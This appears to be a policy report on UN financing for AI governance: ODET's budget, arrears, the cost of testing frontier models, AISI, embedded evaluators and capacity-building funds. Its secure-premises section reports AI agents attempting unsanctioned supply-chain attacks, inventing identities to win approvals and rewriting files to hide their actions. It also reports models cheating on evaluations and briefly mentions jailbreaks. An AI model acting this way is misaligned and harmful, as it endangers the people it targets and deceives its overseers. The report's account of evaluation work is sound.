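The Advisory Committee recommended the six existing posts and opposed all ten new ones. It wanted a full map of the UN's digital work first, to avoid duplication, and suggested that the Assembly review the office's needs in the next budget. The concern about duplication was reasonable, since the envoy's office had received over 500 submissions about digital activities when it surveyed more than 40 UN entities in 2021. The Committee was also strict about small sums. It recommended that the conference department absorb the $24,500 cost of issuing one document, and it took 10 per cent off ODET's requests for consultants and travel.

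The Assembly decides whether to follow the Committee's advice. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* confirms that ODET was set up. If the Assembly followed the advice on posts, ODET started with six, which would cost about $1.2 million a year at the average cost per post. The true figure would be higher because one of the six is an under-secretary-general. The two sums Guterres requested are therefore better treated as upper limits on ODET's regular budget in those years than as the amounts it received.

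In May 2025 Guterres asked for more resources for ODET in his first budget proposal for 2026, but that September he sharply cut the whole proposed budget. The 2027 request for ODET is part of section 1 of the proposed budget, which covers the UN's overall direction and coordination, so the total budget for the year does not show how much is for ODET.

The Advisory Committee gave its view of ODET's size in December 2024, before states had settled what the Panel and the Global Dialogue would do. Eight months later, the Assembly asked the Secretariat to support both bodies but provided no money to enlarge ODET, which would help to run them.

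### Arrears and the cash crisis

When members pay late, the Secretariat can borrow from its reserves, but it also slows hiring and spending, so an approved job may stay unfilled.

Part of the problem is timing. In 2024, the UN collected 102.9 per cent of that year's dues, more than the full amount because some members also paid off old debts, but $490 million of it arrived in December. According to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), the Secretariat had to borrow $250 million from its main cash reserve, $227 million from a special account and $130 million from closed tribunals. It still almost ran out of cash.

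The UN began 2025 with a cash deficit of $135 million and aimed to hold back about $600 million of spending that year, or 17 per cent. By the end of September it had collected 66.2 per cent of the year's dues, down from 78.1 per cent a year earlier, according to Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025). Hindustan Times reports that collections for the year were the lowest in seven years, and that the UN started 2026 with no liquidity reserves. To save money, Guterres kept the New York headquarters warmer over the summer of 2026 than some staff would have liked.

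In October 2026 India's delegate told the Fifth Committee that the latest total for unpaid regular-budget dues was $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier (Business Standard, *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch*, 2026).

| Date | Unpaid regular-budget dues | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $859 million | United Nations |
| End of 2024 | $760 million | United Nations |
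| Autumn 2025 | $1.87 billion | Business Standard |
| End of 2025 | $1.57 billion | Hindustan Times |
| End of April 2026 | $2.8 billion | Hindustan Times |
| Autumn 2026 | $1.46 billion | Business Standard |

These totals depend on the time of year. The April figure is high partly because it includes 2026 bills that members had received only a few months before. Comparing the same point in different years makes more sense. Year-end arrears more than doubled in 2025, while the autumn figure fell by 22 per cent in 2026.

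The autumn improvement came from a single payment of $725 million, which the United States made towards the regular budget in September 2026. This was slightly less than its bill for one year. Without it, unpaid dues would have been about $2.2 billion, more than in autumn 2025. India's delegate said one member still owed over $1.3 billion, more than 90 per cent of the remaining debt. He did not name the country, but it is almost certainly the United States, which owes over $4 billion when peacekeeping is included.

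China paid $641 million the same month. The Hitavada had reported in July that China still owed about $430 million for 2026, so the $641 million may be its total for the year. By 30 September, 141 of the 193 members had paid in full, five more than a year before. Of those, 55 had paid within the 30 days allowed.

In July 2026, the UN was short of cash for work it had already approved. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva within a week of a warning from the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, that the regular budget had no cash beyond August. He promised that the September gathering of world leaders would still take place, and told reporters that the UN would manage it by "scrounging around and stopping other payments".

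### Returning money the UN never received

Until 2026, a UN rule made the shortage worse. When the Secretariat spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference against members' next bills. This is fair when the UN has saved money that members have already paid, but the rule also applied, even to members in arrears, when the Secretariat had spent less because members had not paid.

Suppose that the UN has a budget of 100 every year and that members always leave one-fifth of their bills unpaid. In the first year the UN collects only 80, so it can spend only that much. It then has to credit members with the unspent 20, although it never received that money. Their next bill is therefore 80, of which they pay 64.

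| Year | Budget | Credit from the year before | Bill to members | Collected | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 100 | 36 | 64 | 51 | 49 |

By the third year the UN has about half the money it needs, even though members pay no less reliably than they did at the start. Its income shrinks faster the more they delay. Members still owe the unpaid sums, so the UN can recover if they eventually pay.

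The real process was slower than the example, because credits for 2024 reduced the bills for 2026, but the amounts rose in a similar way. The credits were $114 million against the 2024 bills and $89 million against the 2025 bills. Credits against the 2026 bills would have been $299 million, and Guterres asked members to suspend them. According to Xinhua, Ramanathan told reporters that the UN would have had to return another $420 million in January 2027. That is about 12 per cent of the 2026 budget and more than 120 times what Guterres had requested for ODET.

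On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule on a four-year trial basis. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports that the UN will now return unspent funds only when it has the cash to back them. In the example above, the UN would return nothing after the first year. It would bill members for 100 again and collect 80 instead of 64. If it had received 80 and needed only 75, it would still return the spare 5.

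Reports differ on when the change took effect. Hindustan Times gives 1 July 2026, the day after the vote, and Xinhua gives 1 July 2027, the start of a peacekeeping budget year. The earlier date seems right for the regular budget at least, because Ramanathan counted the $420 million due in January 2027 among the money the change would save. A change that began in July 2027 would come too late to save that money.

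The change stops the UN's income from shrinking further each year but does not make members pay, so in the example the UN is still short by 20 every year. Ramanathan compared the UN to a boat that can now reach the coast for repairs, and said the real solution was for all members to pay in full.

### The cuts of 2026 and the budget for 2027

Guterres launched a reform programme called UN80 in March 2025. That May, he proposed a 2026 budget of $3.71 billion and 13,809 posts. In September he lowered this to $3.24 billion and 11,594 posts, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). A United Nations press release reports that he told the Fifth Committee this was $577 million (15 per cent) and 2,681 posts (19 per cent) less than in 2025. The Secretariat planned to merge administrative services and move some jobs to cheaper cities.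 It also aimed the cuts mainly at its larger departments, so ODET may have avoided the worst of them.

The Assembly approved about $210 million more than the revised proposal, but part of the difference probably covers costs that the proposal left out. The proposal excluded up to $182 million in one-time costs for abolishing and moving posts. It also excluded recosting, the UN's adjustment for inflation, exchange rates and other changes in its costs.

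By October 2026 the Secretariat had lost 3,116 posts, more than Guterres had originally proposed, according to allAfrica (2026). Subtracting these from the 14,275 posts in the 2025 budget leaves 11,159, nine more than the 11,150 in his proposal for 2027. Many of the cuts came through voluntary departures and reassignments, and Guterres said the effect on staff had been much smaller than people might have imagined.

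The 1.2 per cent cut that Guterres announced for 2027 makes sense if the UN either included construction in both years' totals or left it out of both. If the UN left it out, the cut is from about $3.34 billion in 2026 to $3.30 billion in 2027.

The proposals for the two years show an increase instead, from $3.24 billion to $3.30 billion, but this comparison is also misleading because the 2027 proposal is the first to include recosting from the outset.

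The Assembly had apparently not adopted the 2027 budget by 4 December 2026. If the Fifth Committee keeps to the previous year's timetable, it will finish at the end of December. ODET and the Panel's secretariat would then learn how much money they have for 2027 only days before the year begins, and about four months before the second Global Dialogue in May.

### US withdrawals

The United States has left several international organisations under President Trump, Hindustan Times reports. The effect on the UN's AI work depends on who pays for it. An agency with its own membership and budget loses a member's dues when that member leaves. But the United States is still a member of the UN itself, so it still owes 22 per cent of the regular budget, including money for Secretariat offices it dislikes.

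UNESCO is the UN agency most relevant to the Panel. In July 2025 the US State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. UNESCO said at the time that American money made up about 8 per cent of its total budget. That loss is manageable and much smaller than some other UN bodies would suffer. Still, UNESCO will have less money in the months before the second Dialogue, when the Panel will need the staff that UNESCO lends.

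The danger for ODET is that the United States will pay its general UN dues late or only in part. The Hitavada reports that the administration is withholding contributions partly for ideological reasons, although it has agreed to pay some of them. The US share of ODET's requested budget for 2026 is about $760,000, while its whole UN bill for the year is about $760 million. If it paid none of that bill, ODET would have to save cash along with every other part of the Secretariat.

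## What it costs to test a frontier model

Testing a frontier model takes access to it, computing power, a well-designed evaluation, skilled staff and a secure place to work. A public body can buy most of these, and some are cheap even by UN standards. At published prices, running one model eight times through nine public tests costs about $36,000, one per cent of what Guterres requested for ODET for 2026. But the company that owns the model, or its host state, can refuse access however large the tester's budget is.

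### Computing power

Most published prices are for agent benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that an AI agent must complete on its own, such as repairing software or finding information online. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts. That is less than $2 an attempt, but the hardest tests cost far more. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One run costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for a second model to grade the work, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

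A single run is also weak evidence, because agents often fail at a task they have just completed. Hugging Face reports that on one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when an agent had to succeed eight times out of eight. To measure a model's reliability, testers therefore have to pay to run each test several times. They can cut a question-and-answer test to a hundredth of its size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agent benchmarks the best method so far saves only 50 to 70 per cent.

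The budget can also change the result. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the first run, each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and the model solved three more.

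Every solution to those three problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have ruled them all out. The successful attempts on all five problems accounted for at most about $5,400 of the more than $220,000 spent. Nearly all the money went on failed attempts, and nobody could have known in advance which attempts would fail.

| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
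| GAIA (general assistance) | One agent, one run | Up to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | One agent, one run | $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | One agent, eight runs | Over $75,000 | Hugging Face |
| Nine agent benchmarks | Nine models, one run | $40,000 | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| Nine agent benchmarks | Nine models, eight runs | $320,000 | Hugging Face |
| FrontierMath Erdős | One model, one attempt at each problem | $20,000 | Epoch AI |
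| FrontierMath Erdős | All attempts by GPT-6 Astra | Over $220,000 | Epoch AI |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same effect in tests of hacking ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On shorter cyber tasks, the testers raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The longest tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time then went from those that would take a skilled person about two hours to those that would take about 14.

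An institute that can afford only small token budgets may report that a model cannot carry out an attack when the model had only run out of tokens, so a shortage of money is a safety problem. More computing power does not always help, though. On a medical benchmark, every model's score stopped improving within its usual budget.

The cost of testing the newest models is also rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that running the best available model on three benchmarks became three to 18 times more expensive each year. Over the same period, reaching any given level of performance became roughly five to ten times cheaper each year. Testing the best models still became more expensive because they use far more tokens than their predecessors. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the test costs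 ten times as much.

A tester who waits a year can therefore pay much less, but by then the public may have been using the model for months. The range is only a rough guide, since Gundlach and colleagues had five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark. If the range held for two years, the $320,000 set of repeated tests would cost $2.9 million at the low end and over $100 million at the high end. A body that sets its budget a year in advance would probably struggle to plan for that.

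### Test design

AISI said in 2024 that its evaluations had taken thousands of hours to build. Part of the time spent building an evaluation goes into measuring how well people do the same tasks. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an American nonprofit, collected 71 attempts by human experts for a research engineering benchmark, according to Hugging Face. At up to eight hours each, the attempts could have taken as much as 568 hours of skilled work.

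Sharing tools and results makes testing cheaper. AISI gives away Inspect, its testing software. Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 formal problem statements from an existing Google project and built on a free program for checking proofs. A new international body could start with such tools and spend its money on whatever they don't cover. Hugging Face argues that the field wastes a lot of money paying to repeat the same runs, because most testers publish only a final score, not the detailed records others could reuse.

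But a test becomes less reliable once its answers are public, because developers may include them in a model's training data, deliberately or not. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026, less than two months after the benchmark's launch (Epoch AI, 2026). All the models Epoch AI had tested by then were too old to have learnt the solutions, but later models could learn them. In July AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff cannot rely on scores and have to check how a model reached its answer.

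Even a well-funded test may be a poor guide to how a model will behave once people use it, according to Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems become more complex. More money would pay for more research on this, but for now a regulator that paid for tests would get imperfect results.

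### Staff and pay

A small testing programme would spend more on staff than on computing. Ten testers at ODET's rate of $196,000 a post would cost nearly $2 million a year, six times as much as the repeated tests of nine models.

The UN might struggle to hire the right people at that price, since frontier companies can offer them shares as well as high salaries. Matching those offers would quickly use up a public budget. Giving 100 technical staff at AISI a rise of £100,000 each, for example, would cost £10 million a year, or 15 per cent of the £66 million that AISI reported as its yearly funding before October's increase.

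Even so, the British government has recruited well. When Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, arrived in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to AISI (2024). By June 2026 it had over 100 technical staff. Some of its leaders had run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The chance to test unreleased models and influence a government probably helps make up for the institute's lower salaries. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. He chose the job over one at a technology company in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. An international body without access to unreleased models would have less to offer recruits.

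Keeping staff may be harder than finding them. Kommersant, citing the Financial Times, reports that several AISI employees have taken sick leave because of stress. It says morale had fallen and staff had burned out because of tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about how fast the technology is advancing. Many researchers were leaving, and gave moral fatigue and doubts about the safety of their work as reasons. Higher pay might persuade some to stay, but it would not give them more time with a model, since the company decides when to release it.

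Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar complaints. This suggests that the strain comes partly from the pace of the industry, and that a better-funded institute would still face it.

### Secure premises

Anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities has to keep it away from the outside world. AISI reported that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations in 2026 took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that the target relies on.

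Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes what appears to be the same test of Mythos. The model invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide what it had done. Researchers stopped it after about an hour.

In an earlier test, in April, the institute's engineers put an AI agent in a closed environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and a timeline of some of the research. On 1 October, after the more serious incident, the institute described the security changes it had made to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

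AISI had nearly three years of experience and is among the best-funded government bodies in this field. A new international body should therefore expect to spend a lot on containment before any company or government trusts it with an unreleased model. It would also have to pay for on-duty staff who could recognise and stop an attack.

### What public money has bought in Britain

AISI is probably the best example of what a government can buy. Besides its staff and £66 million a year, it has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review would last over three and a half years at £66 million a year, so the £120 million a year assumed in the budget comparison above is probably too high.

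The public computers are most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They help less with a closed model, because its developer normally controls the computers it runs on and decides who may use it.

The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times. Its red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. In another session, the team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The institute passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems.

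Speed has been one of AISI's strengths. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It found a significant improvement in the model's performance on simulated multi-step cyber-attacks. Soon afterwards, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

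AISI also found that in 2026 two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Regulators can use this gap to estimate how long a restriction on a closed model can delay the spread of the same ability. AISI and the American centre, CAISI, jointly evaluated another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

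Besides its work on hacking, the institute examined whether AI models would sabotage safety research, tested the systems companies use to monitor their own AI, and studied whether removing dangerous material from training data makes biological models safer. It found that this filtering works but that further training may undo it.

AISI does all this work on about $89 million a year, which suggests that a public body can test frontier models well for a tiny fraction of what companies spend to build them. But AISI cannot approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye points out, so it relies on the company to address any serious flaw it finds.

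### Access to the models

AISI also relies on companies to give it access to their models, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could block that access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a September Bloomberg report that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

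The administration reversed its position in October. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing a Telegraph report of 11 October, says American developers could again give the institute early access to their models. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change the next day. Asked how long it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

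The institute had the same staff and computers during the block as before, and a larger budget would not have restored its access. Britain regained access through diplomacy. Narayan lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Few governments could call on that kind of help, and Britain is a close ally of the United States. A UN testing body would probably find it harder to regain access, given Washington's opposition to anything resembling global governance of AI.

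Testers also get different levels of access. A tester may get only the finished product, a version with fewer safeguards, or the records of how the company trained it. AISI has pre-deployment access to leading models and says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development methods. But it depends on voluntary agreements, which a company can end more easily than it can escape a law.

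### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies. Later that month, they and four other companies signed a voluntary document that President Trump had presented, pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Evaluators working inside a company could follow a model's development, which outside testers who receive the model shortly before release cannot do.

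Anthropic was the first company to give outside evaluators this level of access. On 15 October it said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what was removed.

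METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

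Who pays depends on the evaluator. Anthropic will directly fund Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will do the work. Nonprofits would use their own money in the pilots Anthropic has discussed with them, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each, which is more than twice what AISI had before October.

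Both arrangements have problems. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, but Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A nonprofit that funds its own evaluations avoids this conflict but has to find donors, and it may have trouble keeping up with a company that releases new models every few months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that the field needs a "viable business model".

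Anthropic's fairly strict conditions for independence bar evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It is unclear how a contractor that Anthropic pays directly meets that standard, unless the fee is a very small part of the contractor's income. METR also keeps the six evaluators apart from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, so those colleagues cannot see what the team learns.

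Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that the law gives bank examiners their access, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets. METR's terms are better than that, which suggests an evaluator with a strong reputation has some bargaining power. A lesser-known one might have to accept the lowest level of access.

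OpenAI had made less visible progress by then. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Embedded evaluators would need those people to talk openly. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, which would help if employees trusted that the interviews would stay private.

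### What reaches the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel runs no tests, so it depends on what companies, national AI institutes and outside evaluators choose or are free to publish. It has found that companies run many safety assessments themselves. The Panel can compare the results and point out gaps, but it cannot repeat an evaluation to check whether the company gave the model enough attempts or a large enough budget.

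Money is part of the reason, as is the Panel's lack of any right to access a model. Eight PaperBench runs with a single agent would cost more than a third of the roughly $200,000 a year that the Panel might need for its meeting and report, excluding staff costs.

Better reporting by companies would help the Panel and cost it less than running its own tests. AISI recommends that testers show how a model's score changes as its token budget grows, which would let the Panel tell whether a model lacks an ability or ran out of tokens. Companies could voluntarily publish these results for evaluations they already run, at almost no cost to the UN.

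## States that cannot afford to take part

A well-funded international regulator would still depend on its member states to negotiate the rules, put them into national law and apply them. Most states lack the people and equipment to do all of this for AI. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, had no national AI strategy, according to the UN report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (Guterres, 2025, A/79/966).

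The weakness of most members matters less for some rules than for others. If the United States and China limited how companies may train frontier models, the limit would cover nearly every company that trains them. But people use these models all over the world, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model. The effect of a rule about using AI or reporting incidents therefore depends on each state's ability to apply it. A company might also move risky work to a country that cannot inspect it.

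### From negotiation to enforcement

To negotiate, a state needs diplomats who can follow the talks and technical advisers who can explain what a draft clause would mean in practice. Travel alone is a burden for the smallest states. The UN estimates that a trip costs $3,300 to $4,400, so sending two people to five meetings a year would cost $33,000 to $44,000. That is similar to the roughly $35,000 a year that each of the UN's smallest contributors pays towards its regular budget. A ministry with one digital specialist could also follow only a few of the 25 work items on AI agents in a single ITU study group.

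Attendance has improved. The first Global Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries, and Guterres said that 111 of them had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica. Donors may pay for delegates from developing countries to travel to the Dialogue, but those delegates still need advisers at home to prepare them.

Turning an international rule into national law takes lawyers, a ministry to lead the work and a decision about who will enforce it. Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, from 0 to 4. In tier 0, governments have very little AI expertise and mostly lack rules on data. Countries in tier 1 usually have a national strategy and some computers in universities or public bodies, and Guterres considers them able to take part effectively in international talks. But a strategy does not have the force of law, and many countries that have one lack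 a clear plan for carrying it out.

Training officials is one of the cheaper remedies. Germany's development agency runs a five-module course that teaches them to write AI procurement guidelines and assess the effects of algorithms. According to the same UN report, over 87 per cent of its graduates have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. That figure seems implausibly high, since a national strategy requires the work of a whole government and most governments in the poorest countries don't have one.

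Applying the law needs investigators, testers and people who can respond to incidents. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to a World Bank report cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Even a poor government could probably find the $36,000 that a repeated set of public tests on one model costs, but it would have much more trouble hiring people to interpret the results. Britain's AISI, by comparison, has over 100 technical staff.

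Poorer states cannot simply rely on AISI's results either, because models behave differently in other languages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text. Safeguards may also miss local forms of misuse, such as a scam in an East African language that uses mobile money. According to a Gates Foundation report cited in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), the leading speech recognition programs have error rates of under 6 per cent in English but over 60 per cent in Yoruba.

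A country can check for such gaps with test questions that native speakers have helped to write, as UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* explains. A poorer state would probably do best to start with these tests, since it already has the speakers and would need few computers to run them.

### Who can build, inspect or audit AI

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Scientific Panel wrote that "most Member States" depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) described this more narrowly, as a warning that poorer nations could be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on. Many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and most of their governments have too few technical staff.

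Few countries can build leading models. Of the 107 notable AI models that the Panel counted for 2025, 59 came from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. A regulator does not need to be able to build such models, as Britain shows by testing American ones. Money helps little with inspecting a closed model, because that depends on access. A bigger budget would make a real difference to auditing a company's safety work, which takes skilled staff.

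Rich countries don't always use the capacity they have. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that 83 per cent of OECD members have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before a system goes into use. Poorer countries, however, are less able to limit the damage when someone misuses AI.

### The financing options in A/79/966

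In the Global Digital Compact, the General Assembly asked Guterres for ways to pay for AI capacity, and he reported in July 2025. He defined a minimum for countries in tier 0, consisting of skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and some international cooperation, but gave no total for what the world needs. He thought a fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of these countries to tier 1 in two to four years.

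The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states. If the fund were split equally among them, each would get between about $3 million and $16 million a year, while AISI spends about $89 million a year. Each country would also have to buy computers, collect data and train workers with its share, so its regulators would receive only part of the money.

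Governments and others had already announced much larger sums by then. A summit on AI in Africa had resolved to create a $60 billion fund, and the European Union had launched €200 billion of investment. But Guterres warned that several announcements had no identified source of funding and many covered only one country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent announcements.

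Private lenders are unlikely to fill the gap, because investments in tiers 0 and 1 rarely earn enough to justify the risk. Guterres therefore proposed a grant fund and other ways of raising and spending money, all of them voluntary.

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Governments and foundations pay into one fund, which makes grants to the least prepared countries | Donors have to come forward |
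| Transaction contribution | Large technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions | Companies can stop donating |
| Digital asset contribution | Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar businesses donate a small share of each transaction | It needs extra financial safeguards |
| Co-financing | Development banks lend alongside the fund's grants | Countries have to repay the loans |
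| Performance-based grants | The fund pays when a country reaches an agreed target | Countries may need money before they reach it |
| AI development bonds | Investors lend money now, and donors repay them over many years | Interest uses up part of the donations |
| Debt swaps | A creditor cancels debt if the country spends the same amount on AI | The country has to find the money itself |
| Blended finance | Grants reduce the risk for investors in local AI companies | Companies must be able to earn a return |
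| Loan securitisation | An international body turns local banks' AI loans into securities, and the banks agree to make more such loans | Borrowers must be able to repay |
| Coordination platform | Funders share plans and avoid paying for the same work twice | It provides no money |
| Matching of gifts in kind | Companies and others offer computing credits, training or data to countries that request them | Countries may come to depend on the giver |

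To raise $1 billion a year from the transaction contribution, the platforms would have to apply the higher rate to $2 trillion of transactions or the lower one to $10 trillion. Guterres compares the idea to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health body, since 2006. At that pace, an AI fund would take more than 20 years to collect $3 billion.

Bonds could provide money sooner. For vaccines, donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, can spend the proceeds immediately. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years, but they mostly bring future donations forward. Guterres suggests using such bonds for data centres. They may not suit this purpose, because Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years,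 and donors might still be paying for a poor country's machines long after it had scrapped them.

A debt swap has a different weakness. Suppose a country owes $50 million and its creditor agrees to cancel the debt if the country spends $50 million on AI. A country that could have repaid the debt can now keep that money at home, but one that could never have repaid it doesn't have $50 million for AI either.

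### The global fund since 2024

In September 2024, the High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund so that every country would have enough capacity to understand AI, adapt it to local needs and join international work on it. It had found no existing fund with the scale and mandate to do this. The UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund had little AI expertise and trouble raising money from companies, and it did not always pay organisations outside the UN.

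Guterres's 2025 report added details of how the fund might operate. Donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would sit on a steering committee, and independent experts would assess investments. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and it could close once it had met its goals.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a fund of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026). UN India reports that he described this as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. The sum is also close to the UN's annual regular budget.

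In September 2026 Guterres was still calling for the fund, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The organisers of the Barbados summit on 23 November expected pledges, but the fund was still a proposal afterwards. Xinhua reports that the summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but this did not oblige them to pay. More than two years after the Advisory Body's recommendation, apparently nobody had pledged or paid any money towards the fund's $3 billion target.

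A related network has made more progress. It has 27 centres for AI capacity-building in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Such centres can share training and equipment, but they do not replace a fund. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so the fund will lose its main advocate unless his successor takes it up.

### Help from the companies that states need to regulate

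Some critics think the UN's plan would leave poorer countries more dependent on the largest AI companies. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN warns about the power of a few companies while relying on their investment, expertise and computing power to spread AI. A country could have a domestic firm build its data centre but still need Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models, so it would have more AI without much more control over it.

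Guterres's 2025 report partly supports this criticism. He suggested that companies could provide services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and talent. A government whose hospitals run on donated computing credits may hesitate to fine the donor. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI saw a similar danger in the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". The company's host state can also cut off access, as happened to Anthropic's customers during the 18-day suspension in June.

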